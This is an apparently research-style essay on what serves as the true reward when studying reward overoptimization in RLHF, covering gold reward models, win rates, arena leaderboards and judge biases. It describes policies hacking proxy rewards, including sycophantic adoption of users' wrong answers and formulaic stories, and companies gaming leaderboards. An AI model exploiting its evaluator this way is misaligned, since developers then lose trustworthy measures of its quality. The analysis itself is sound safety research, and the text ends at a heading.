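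Carlsmith concludes that a person can choose to treat some process as authoritative, but nothing forces the choice. A developer can likewise define R as the majority verdict of five doctors, each given a day and the same file in the same order. This gives a definite R without requiring anyone to imagine an all-knowing being, whose opinions Carlsmith suspects an ordinary person would find incomprehensible. But the verdict's authority comes from the developer's decision to use it.

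### What the theorems yield

If idealization gives a single judgment of each response, R is an ordinary reward function. Where Theorem 1 applies, the reward that fits the actual raters is a hackable proxy for R unless it is trivial or equivalent to R. Collecting more choices from the same raters does not change that. Giving them more time or better tools may reduce how much true reward can be lost in training, but the proxy stays hackable until both rewards give the same ranking.

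Suppose instead that an ideal rater's judgment depends on the order in which she receives information. The patient with the frightening test result can again get a blunt, gentle or evasive answer. If the rater first hears from patients who felt deceived, she values these answers at 2, 1 and 0. If she first hears from patients who panicked, she values them at 1, 2 and 0. By Theorem 1, every non-trivial proxy is hackable with respect to at least one of these rewards, as with two raters who disagree.

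Some proxies are still better than others, despite the theorem. The evasive answer comes last in both orders. A proxy that scores the answers 3, 3 and 0 is the sum of the two ideal rewards, so it never reverses the order of two policies that both rewards rank the same way. A proxy that scores them 3, 3 and 4, perhaps because evasive answers never upset anybody, gives its highest score to the answer that the ideal rater puts last in either case.

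The theorems no longer apply if the model being trained also supplies the rater's information. In a debate, training changes the arguments the judge hears, so it can change her verdict on the same answer. If R is her verdict after hearing the current debaters, it changes as they train, and there is no fixed function to compare the proxy with. R stays fixed if it is instead the verdict she would reach after hearing the best possible arguments, or after reading a file that the model cannot edit.

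## A large reward model as the true reward

An experiment on overoptimization needs the true reward of a great many responses, including odd ones that a policy writes only after long training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that human evaluation is expensive and too slow to track a training run. Many experimenters therefore use a gold reward model, which labels the comparisons in place of raters and later measures how much true reward the optimized policy earns.

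### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Later versions of the design mostly follow Gao and colleagues, who proceeded like this:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on people's comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its score is R.
2. A policy that had learned to imitate human-written answers produced pairs of responses to the same prompt. The gold model scored both, and the researchers always recorded the higher-scoring one as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, and they set a tenth of them aside for testing.
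3. They trained proxy reward models on the rest, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Two smaller ones hardly beat guessing, so they left those out.
4. They optimized a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy at a time, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score.

The gold score, which the optimization did not use, rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The researchers saw similar curves on a second task, in which a model answers questions using a web browser.

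### The two curves

Gao and colleagues shifted the gold score so that the initial policy averages 0, and scaled it to a variance of 1. They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score then follows

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it. For best-of-n, the KL divergence was taken to equal its upper bound, log n − (n − 1)/n.

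The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 at a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples, and returns to 0 at a divergence of 16. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, hacking begins only at the return to 0, when the policy has lost its entire gain.

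The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10, and the formula predicted the gold scores accurately. This is good evidence for the formula because they chose it before collecting the new data. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near zero divergence, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

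Larger proxies did better. β fell smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of proxy size, so the researchers could predict the peak gold score for a given proxy size. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved on chance, whatever their size. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. The researchers had expected it to overoptimize faster, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

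They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new comparisons and retraining the proxy during training. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up across rounds, splitting the optimization into k rounds raises the final gold score by β × d × log k. They did not test this estimate by running several rounds.

### How much the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the largest KL divergence that the developer allows. The achievable gain in gold reward then grows like

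√(min{log M, K})

The theory treats all responses as a single list. Each response has a gold reward, drawn independently from the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy's choices don't depend on the rewards, so its average reward is the mean of the distribution. Two separate limits apply to any policy meant to do better.

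The KL limit comes from a standard inequality. For any positive t, a policy within divergence K of one that chooses blindly can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). With K = 2, no policy can average more than 2 standard deviations above the mean.

The data limit depends on how many responses the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of these could answer the prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other response, so a policy can't do better than pick the best of those 2pM. The largest of m normal draws lies about σ√(2 log m) above the mean, and the exact bound here is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). If every response could answer every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise this limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

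A developer can come within a constant factor of the combined limit by picking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair once. With 300,000 comparisons, that is enough to rank 774 responses. Using so few responses loses little, because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M. Aouad and colleagues prove that the same law holds when the labels contain Bradley–Terry noise. They conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM), since a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

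To test the law, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users, and the gold model labeled 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 in total. They trained proxies on growing portions of this data, optimized against each by best-of-n with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score during optimization. With the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for one in M. The pattern held when they added enough noise to flip a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-n with the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, computed over the sampled responses.

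However, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M) did. The two are nearly linear functions of each other between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so the experiment is clear evidence of slow, logarithmic growth but weak evidence for the square root.

The theory also does not explain everything that happened in the experiment. Its ideal proxy gives each response its average gold reward in light of the comparisons, and optimizing that proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward. The theory therefore explains why the gold score has a ceiling, but any fall in the score must come from real proxies being worse than the ideal one. The theory also makes the strong assumption that the rewards of different responses are independent. Aouad and colleagues tested their proxies on 128 new prompts, so the proxies had seen none of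 the responses they scored. If rewards were independent, the proxies would not have helped there. They did help because similar texts have similar gold scores, which the theory represents only loosely through p. The real gold scores were also not normally distributed. For each of four prompts the researchers examined, the scores had a longer tail on the low side.

### A penalty for unlikely text

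In the RLHF experiment of *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan used a strong gold model with 8 billion parameters, a much weaker proxy with 70 million, and a policy with 1.4 billion. They compared the usual KL penalty with a penalty based on chi-squared divergence, which their theorem about correlated proxies recommends. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. If a response goes from 0.1% of the output to 10%, it adds 0.46 to the KL divergence but 10 to the chi-squared divergence, so the chi-squared penalty penalizes text that the reference policy would almost never write far more heavily.

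| Policy | Gold score (median of five runs) |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 |
| Optimized without a penalty | 9.16 |
| Optimized with a KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Optimized with a chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

Using either penalty mattered much more than the choice between them. The two penalized policies differ by 0.13 in gold score, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. The chi-squared runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The researchers tried a range of strengths for each penalty and report the one with the highest gold score, which a developer without a gold model couldn't do. The gold score was only 12.73 when the KL penalty was at about a third of its best strength.

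Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, and worked like stopping training early. The two findings are compatible, because an unpenalized policy that trains for long enough goes far past the point where its gold score peaks. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on the details of training.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan also ran experiments outside language, such as controlling traffic and dosing insulin, in which they trained one policy directly on the true reward to see how well a policy could do. They skipped this step for RLHF because they found that the "true" reward could be hacked with enough optimization. But if R is the true reward, maximizing R can't be hacking it. The researchers must have seen responses that scored well on the 8-billion-parameter model but were plainly bad, and so used a further standard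 that is not in their equations.

### How well the stand-in fits the theorems

A gold reward model meets all the theorems' requirements for R. It assigns a fixed number to any text, and the average of those numbers gives a complete ranking of policies with no cycles. Researchers can therefore measure how much gold reward a policy loses when it is optimized against a hackable proxy.

Researchers can also find out why the gold score falls. The labels of Gao and colleagues contain no noise, so a proxy can't learn the spacing of the gold scores from them. But wrong spacing alone can't make the gold score fall under best-of-n sampling, which would still return the response with the highest gold score. The falls they observed must come from proxies that put some responses in the wrong order.

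For some questions, the gold model is the true reward rather than a stand-in for it, because the task is to recover that particular function. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the reward behind a trained model from its outputs alone. They trained models on five known reward models in turn and compared each reconstruction with the original, finding an average correlation of 0.885.

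Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, averaged two gold models, one built on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.1, so that their true reward depended less on one network. They trained small policies for 600 steps with a KL penalty. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. The gold score mostly levelled off, dropping at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. They attribute the small size of this drop to the penalty.

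The gold models also penalized an error that the proxies did not. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, responses that adopted it received about the same proxy reward as those that didn't, but gold scores 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. A gold model can reveal a proxy's error this way only if it does not share that error.

### Errors that both models make

Suppose padding an answer lowers its quality from 5 to 4, and both models overrate the padded version by 2 points. Both scores then rise from 5 to 6, and the experiment records an improvement. Only errors that the models don't share show up as overoptimization.

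The design makes shared errors likely because the proxy learns from the gold model's labels, including its mistakes, as if they were preferences. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the proxy would reproduce all of those mistakes. The two models may also have learned the same mistakes from similar pretraining text. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to real RLHF.

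Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer, using 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. The overlap was substantial, and larger for more accurate models. So a stronger gold model might make fewer errors, but the remaining ones might be more like those of other strong models. The questions were mostly multiple-choice, and reward models could behave differently.

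Using several gold models helps only with errors that they don't all make. If every evaluator adds the same 2 points for padding, the differences between their scores are the same as if none did. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point formally and concludes that agreement among judges cannot reveal an error they all make. The two gold models of Wang and colleagues had a correlation of 0.925, but both belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and, like the proxies, come from the Qwen and Llama families. Judges from Google and Anthropic agreed with the gold models' choices on 85% to 87% of test pairs, but they are also language models, so this check can't rule out an error common to all of them.

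In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. They used this gold judge to train two types of smaller judges, one that gave its verdict immediately and one that reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges matched the gold verdicts more often on existing stories. But when the smaller judges trained policies to write new stories, the gold judge gave higher peak ratings to the policies trained by the immediate-verdict judges in seven of eight comparisons.

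The gold judge itself gives immediate verdicts, and all the models in the study come from the Qwen3 family. Raychev and colleagues suggest that judges may fall back on their original models' preferences when they face unfamiliar text. If so, part of the advantage would come from the smaller judges' resemblance to the gold judge rather than from better stories. They did not test this.

The researchers did ask a different Qwen3 judge, with 235 billion parameters, to compare the two kinds of policy on 40 prompts in each of two settings. The gold judge had rated the policies trained on immediate verdicts 135 and 269 Elo points higher in these settings, which on the usual Elo scale means they should win about 68% and 82% of comparisons. With the other judge, they won 17 of 40 and 25 of 40. The sample is small, and the researchers had picked each policy at the stage where the gold judge rated it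 highest, which inflates the gold ratings. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that much of the advantage depends on which model serves as the true reward. In one of the two settings, 94% of the winning policy's stories opened with the same line, which most people who read several of them would count against it.

Errors in the gold model can also distort the results in the other direction. If a policy learns an unusual style that people like but that was not in the gold model's training data, the gold score may fall even though the writing has improved. The overoptimization measured in these experiments can therefore be larger or smaller than the loss in quality a person would see.

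### Comparing gold scores with human ratings

The gold judge of Raychev and colleagues agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of 1,000 story pairs held out from its training. Votes depend partly on things like when someone posts. The test also used only stories written by people, and no person rated the stories that the optimized policies wrote, where the judge is most likely to go wrong.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used human ratings instead of a gold model as the true reward. In existing collections of summaries, translations and stories rated by several people, they treated one rater's scores as the proxy and the average of the others' scores as the true reward. In another test, GPT-4o supplied the proxy scores. They then simulated optimization by giving more weight to items with high proxy scores, as the exact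 solution of the KL-penalized objective does, and calculated how the average human rating changed.

They proved that, for a small KL divergence K, the change in human rating is approximately

A × √K + B × K

where A measures how well the proxy tracks the human ratings and B measures how the curve bends. This has the same form as the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues, with α in place of A and −β in place of B. The proof requires only mild conditions on the two scores, so over short distances a curve of this form should appear whether a gold model or a group of people supplies the truth. The researchers estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the human ratings of the rest, more accurately than when they used A alone.

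However, they tested only KL divergences up to 0.1. Best-of-n sampling reaches 0.19 with just two samples, and the curves of Gao and colleagues extend to about 10. The human ratings also covered a fixed set of existing texts, so the simulated policy could not produce the strange text that appears late in training. In a separate test with actual policy training, the gain was about half what the simulation implied at the same divergence, and a reward model again supplied the scores. The results support the early part of the gold-model curves, where the true reward rises, but they don't cover the later part, where it falls.

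Comparing average scores is less informative, because a reward that is too high by the same amount everywhere still ranks all policies correctly. In *CogEvol* (2026), a project that trains models to generate learning pages, the automatic reward averaged 0.54 on 128 pages, while human ratings averaged 0.25 on the same 0-to-1 scale. This difference alone doesn't show that the reward is a bad guide. Testing a gold model would require people to rate responses from before, during and after optimization, to see whether their ratings peak at the same point as the gold score.

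## Model judges and human win rates as the true reward

Gold reward models are mainly a research tool. To compare a new model with an old one, developers usually have both answer the same prompts and count how often a judge prefers the new model's answer. The judge is either a strong language model or a crowd of users. Developers report the win rate as a measure of quality, and some studies of overoptimization use it as the true reward.

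### What a win rate measures

Take one prompt and a fixed opponent, such as an older model that gives answer z with probability μ(z). Let P(y over z) be the chance that the judge prefers y to z. The chance that y beats the opponent's answer is

W(y) = sum over answers z of μ(z) × P(y over z)

and the win rate of a policy π on this prompt is

win rate(π) = sum over responses y of π(y) × W(y)

A benchmark averages this over its prompts, which gives the formula for average reward in Theorem 1 with W in place of R. W gives each response a fixed number between 0 and 1, so a win rate against a fixed opponent meets the theorem's requirements whatever the judge's preferences. Even a judge with cyclic preferences produces a consistent ranking, because W compares every response with the same opponent.

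W also determines how far apart the rewards are, which recorded choices do not. The gap between two responses' rewards under W is the difference in their chances of beating the opponent, so it depends on the opponent. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, and the bottom, middle and top responses have Bradley–Terry rewards of 0, 1 and 2. One policy always gives the middle response, and another gives the top and bottom responses equally often, so both have an average Bradley–Terry reward of 1.

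| Opponent | W(bottom) | W(middle) | W(top) | Win rate, always middle | Win rate, half top and half bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the bottom response | 50% | 73% | 88% | 73% | 69% |
| Always gives the top response | 12% | 27% | 50% | 27% | 31% |

The steady policy wins more often against the weak opponent, and the erratic one wins more often against the strong opponent. A decent answer already beats a weak opponent most of the time, so an excellent one raises the win rate only a little, while a bad one lowers it a lot. Against a strong opponent, only an excellent answer has much of a chance. The two win rates are therefore a hackable pair, even though the judge and the prompt are the same.

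### From prompt to score

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, describe a judge-based comparison in full. They started from 135,634 battles on Chatbot Arena, each consisting of a user's request, two anonymous models' answers, and the user's vote. They kept battles with a single request, a clear winner and at most 6,000 tokens of text, then chose nine models with enough battles against each other. Their results cover 4,000 battles between 33 pairs of these models.

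Each judge received the request and both answers without the models' names, wrote a short justification, and chose A, B or tie. It then judged the same answers in the opposite order. A model won if the judge picked its answer both times. Any other outcome counted as a tie, worth half a win to each side. A Bradley–Terry fit turned the results for all 33 pairs into one ranking.

Each of these choices changes W. The prompts determine which tasks count, and the instructions determine how the judge handles them. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) changed only the format of a judge's verdict, from a structured object to a bare symbol, and the judge then agreed with its earlier verdicts on 47.2% of 500 items. Naming the judge model is therefore not enough to define a true reward.

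On a public arena, users write the prompts. According to the *FAQ* of Arena (the current name of the company behind Chatbot Arena), a user sees two anonymous answers and votes, and only then learns which models wrote them. Votes cast after the names appear don't count. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site normally picks models with equal probability but shows new and leading ones more often. It lists a model only after at least 1,000 votes, and reweights the votes so that unequal exposure doesn't bias the scores.

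The rating comes from a logistic regression, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. Each battle is a row of data with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. The regression finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Reward models are fitted the same way, but they score single responses. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of battles. In an example from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, using data released in July 2025, the top model scored 1,124 and the tenth 1,061, so the top model should beat the tenth only about 59% of the time.

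An arena rating is closely related to W. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by average win share, and it likewise ranks candidate models by their average win rate against the pool of existing models, as long as the pool's ratings stay fixed.

But the pool changes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists five additions to the text leaderboard in the first 26 days of October 2026. The prompts change too. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. Requests in these chats tend to be longer and harder, and more often involve code. Arena scores from one year and the next therefore measure different rewards.

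### Overoptimization measured by win rates

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the gold score with a win rate. It studied methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which skip the separate reward model. DPO adjusts the policy until its probabilities, relative to those of the reference policy, predict raters' choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward is effectively the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference policy, multiplied by the strength of the KL penalty.

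They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven penalty strengths. The true reward was the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. Because the dataset summaries stayed fixed, this win rate is a proper reward function.

The win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference policy. With weak penalties, it usually peaked after training on a quarter of the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost at once, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under IPO, one of the methods. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, d × (α − β × log d), also fitted the win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n,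 fitted about as well. The experiment therefore supports a rise and fall with d but doesn't single out one formula.

The result matters because people supplied the training labels, whereas a gold reward model both labels the training data and judges the outcome. However, the decline in win rate might partly reflect GPT-4's preferences, and the researchers did not check it with human raters.

The learned reward's accuracy in predicting people's choices was a poor guide to the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues explain this with a prompt that has three possible responses, where raters compared the first two twice and each won once. A policy that always gives the third response, which no rater has seen, then satisfies DPO's objective as well as one that splits evenly between the first two. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so training can move probability to responses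 that raters never compared.

### How far judges, users and experts agree

Han and Kim compared five judges with the users' votes. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The table also shows how many of the 36 pairs of models each judge ranked in the opposite order from the voters.

| Judge | κ with users' votes | Pairs of models in the opposite order (of 36) | Same verdict in both answer orders |
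|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 | 79% |

They had predicted that rankings would stay the same under a different judge even if individual verdicts changed, but the data did not support this. Two cheap judges matched the voters more closely than the larger Claude models did. That makes them better predictors of Arena votes, but it is not evidence that their verdicts are more correct.

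Much of the disagreement on single battles may come from the voters, since each battle has just one vote. Han and Kim report that Arena's own team had twelve models judge 1,460 battles from 2026. Even when all twelve picked the same answer, the user agreed only 60.6% of the time. Averaging removes some of this noise. Human votes gave a clear winner for 23 of the 33 pairs of models, and Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked that winner in 22. GPT-6 Luna picked a clear winner for 14 of the 23 and matched the human winner on 7.

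Experts and crowd workers differ as well. Jha used MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers. On the 2,885 items where the members of each group agreed with each other, the two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of them and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. These are the easier items, since the two experts disagreed with each other on about half of the full dataset. All three model judges that Jha tested agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

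Both groups nevertheless ranked the dataset's six models in the same order. This is weak evidence that their rewards are equivalent, because two rewards can agree on six policies and still rank many others differently. Jha estimates that switching from crowd to expert labels would change the order of a six-model leaderboard 28% of the time and a ten-model leaderboard 86% of the time. Training involves far more than ten policies and uses the labels on individual items.

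A model judge's agreement with experts also depends on the field. *Before the Action* (2026) compared a model judge's ranking of 16 models at forming hypotheses with a ranking based on 1,500 expert judgments. The top three matched exactly in biomedical science and financial analysis, but in biomedical science the judge placed one lower-ranked model nine places away from its expert ranking.

### Position, length and family

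Many model judges change their verdict when the two answers swap places. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found such reversals in 55.4% of comparisons by four families of open-weight models, which picked the answer shown first 78% of the time. The three judges in Jha's study reversed 24% to 45% of the time. Some judges are much steadier. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), which compares research ideas, ten of eleven judges were consistent in 70.6% to 92.5% of cases, while GPT-4o was consistent in 45.0%. Running both orders and counting reversals as ties cancels the effect of position, but it also discards any real preference the judge had in those cases.

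People have a position bias too. Arena found that voters in converted chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. It added a term for each effect to the regression to account for them.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang used the same technique to control for style. They added the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists as extra variables in the regression. Length had by far the largest effect. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

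Whether this correction brings the rating closer to the true reward depends on what the true reward is. If users like long answers because they contain more, length is part of quality. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that longer answers may have more substance, and that what counts as a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". Subtracting the effect of length treats the preference for long answers as a mistake, and the votes can't show whether it is one, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

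Judges may also favour answers from related models. This is hard to measure, because a judge that often picks its own family's answers may simply be recognizing good answers. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared the support each family's answers got from that family's judge with the support the same answers got from the other judges. No judge rated its own output. Every family got extra support from its own judge, ranging from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. For comparison, the median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge-based benchmark, was 1.09 points.

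Familiarity may explain much of this preference for related models. On average, the judges assigned each token of an answer from their own family about twice the probability they assigned to tokens from other families. Adding this probability to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues caution that this does not establish a cause. Not all commercial judges show the same preference. Han and Kim found that Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own company's models more than human voters did, while Haiku did the opposite and GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's.

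### Optimizing for the arena

Companies have a commercial reason to do well on a public leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million Chatbot Arena battles and found that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

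Publishing the best of many scores overstates quality, because the highest score is partly luck. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

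In its reply, Arena pointed out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. The company rejected a simulated gain of 100 points because it depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It also said that every company may test privately and that helping developers find their best version is good. In September 2025 it began marking the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until they collect enough votes after release.

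New votes remove the luck, but they don't correct for a model that has learned to please Arena's users in particular, which is a closer parallel to reward hacking. Singh and colleagues trained a model on data mixtures in which 0%, 30% or 70% came from the arena. Its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from arena prompts, rose from 23.5% with no arena data to 49.9% with 70%, while performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model as the judge, so the result is not direct evidence about human votes.

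That objection is fair, but it also weakens the case for using ArenaHard as a substitute for the arena. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two. A correlation across existing models does not guarantee that the scores will still move together once developers train for one of them.

### A written text as the objective

Some developers write down what they want, either in a rubric that lists criteria for a task or in a constitution or model specification that sets out general principles for a model's behaviour. A model judge then decides which of two answers follows the text better, and its verdicts can be used for training or evaluation. The true reward is then how well an answer follows the text, correctly interpreted, rather than anyone's preference, and the judge's verdict is a proxy for it.

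A written specification has the advantage of staying the same throughout training, but a reader must interpret it before it yields scores. Suppose a specification requires a chatbot to explain the law without giving legal advice, and a tenant asks whether her landlord may keep her deposit. The chatbot can quote the statute, apply it to her case, or refuse. One reader considers applying the statute a form of explanation, and scores the three answers 1, 2 and 0. Another considers it advice, and scores them 2, 0 and 1. The two readings are a hackable pair, but both rank quoting the statute above refusing, so a judge that ranks refusing above quoting is wrong on either reading.

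*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) measured how differently people apply the same text. In 204 comparisons, two of the researchers read a student's written profile and chose which of two answers the student would prefer. They agreed on 55% of the cases that were hardest for the model judge and on 82% of those where it was most certain. The judge disagreed with them about as much as they disagreed with each other, and larger judges did no better. These numbers may not hold for specifications, which prescribe behaviour rather than describe a person, but both kinds of text require readers to apply them to cases they do not mention.

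More specific criteria may not make model judges agree much more often. *JudgeProfile* (2026) asked model judges which answer was better overall and how the answers compared on 87 named attributes. With a single reading of each item, judges agreed on 76.5% of attribute judgments and 76.7% of overall preferences. Limiting the comparison to the 20 attributes that judges applied most reliably raised agreement to 81.0%. Agreement was about 90% when the comparison covered only attributes on which both judges had reached a stable verdict.

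A text can also fail to express what its writers wanted. Arena ranks AI agents partly on a "steerability" score, which originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake as soon as a user pointed it out. A model could therefore earn credit only after making a mistake, and making more mistakes gave it more chances to pass. Arena rewrote the definition in September 2026. Two weeks later, it replaced the fixed rules for scoring agents' command-line use with a model judge, which shifted many models' scores. The old rules had counted correct tests and empty searches as failures.

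Arena's staff could see that the old definitions were wrong only by comparing them with a purpose the definitions did not contain. If developers amend a specification whenever they dislike its answer, the specification is a proxy, and the true reward is the developers' judgment. If the specification is binding, the developers have to accept even unwelcome results as correct.

### When the judge resembles the training signal

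If a developer trains a model against the same judge, prompts and opponent that the evaluation uses, the proxy and the true reward are the same function, so the evaluation can't reveal overoptimization, whatever errors the judge makes. Changing only the opponent makes the two rewards hackable, as with the three responses above, but if the judge scores padded answers too highly, padding would still raise both win rates.

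Developers can easily end up using related graders for both training and evaluation. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes automatic graders that filter training data, supply rewards during reinforcement learning and pick the best answer when a model is in use. It warns that a grader's accuracy on a test set may not predict how well it does these jobs. If a developer also evaluates the finished model with a related grader, that evaluation is not independent of the training.

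The family effect suggests that evaluating a policy with a different model from the training judge's family is a weak safeguard. Training against a judge could teach the policy to write text that is familiar to that judge, and other models in the family might then favour the text too. Awuni and colleagues mention this leakage of preferences between training and evaluation, but they compared finished models and did not measure it.

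*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers, found that extra model judges do not necessarily add independent measurements. A majority vote of eight judges predicted human labels worse than a single small model trained on human preferences. Han and Kim found that requiring judges from two companies to agree made conclusions more accurate on average, but only because it filtered out GPT-6 Luna's errors. Haiku and Flash-Lite gained nothing from checking each other, because both reached the same one wrong conclusion. Telling these two cases apart would have required human votes.

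Rafailov and colleagues train on people's labels and measure with a model judge, which looks safer. However, Jha suggests that model judges may side with crowd workers because developers often train models on preferences collected from paid crowds. Jha could not test this because the three judges' training data are not public. If Jha is right, a judge from an unrelated company can still share the biases of the raters whose choices trained the policy, and checking for those biases would require labels from someone else, such as experts.

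## Hackability against a set of possible true rewards

Hurried raters, ideal raters who heard the arguments in different orders, and two readers of one specification can supply different true rewards. An analysis can keep every reward function that the evidence does not rule out, instead of choosing one, and look for guarantees that hold for every reward in this plausible set. Such a guarantee holds for the real R as long as R is in the set.

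### Almost every set defeats every proxy

The earlier result about two raters who disagree also applies to a set of possible true rewards. If the set contains two non-trivial rewards that are not equivalent, no proxy can be equivalent to both. When the available policies include an open set, Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues then implies that every non-trivial proxy is hackable against at least one of the two.

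This result holds for all but a few sets. For one prompt, two non-trivial rewards are equivalent only if multiplying one by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other. With many prompts, the constant can vary, but the multiplier must be the same for every prompt. Suppose a reward model matches the true reward except that it doubles the differences between answers to cooking questions. It is still hackable, because it can favour a policy that gives slightly better recipes but worse medical advice.

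### Beating the reference policy under every reward

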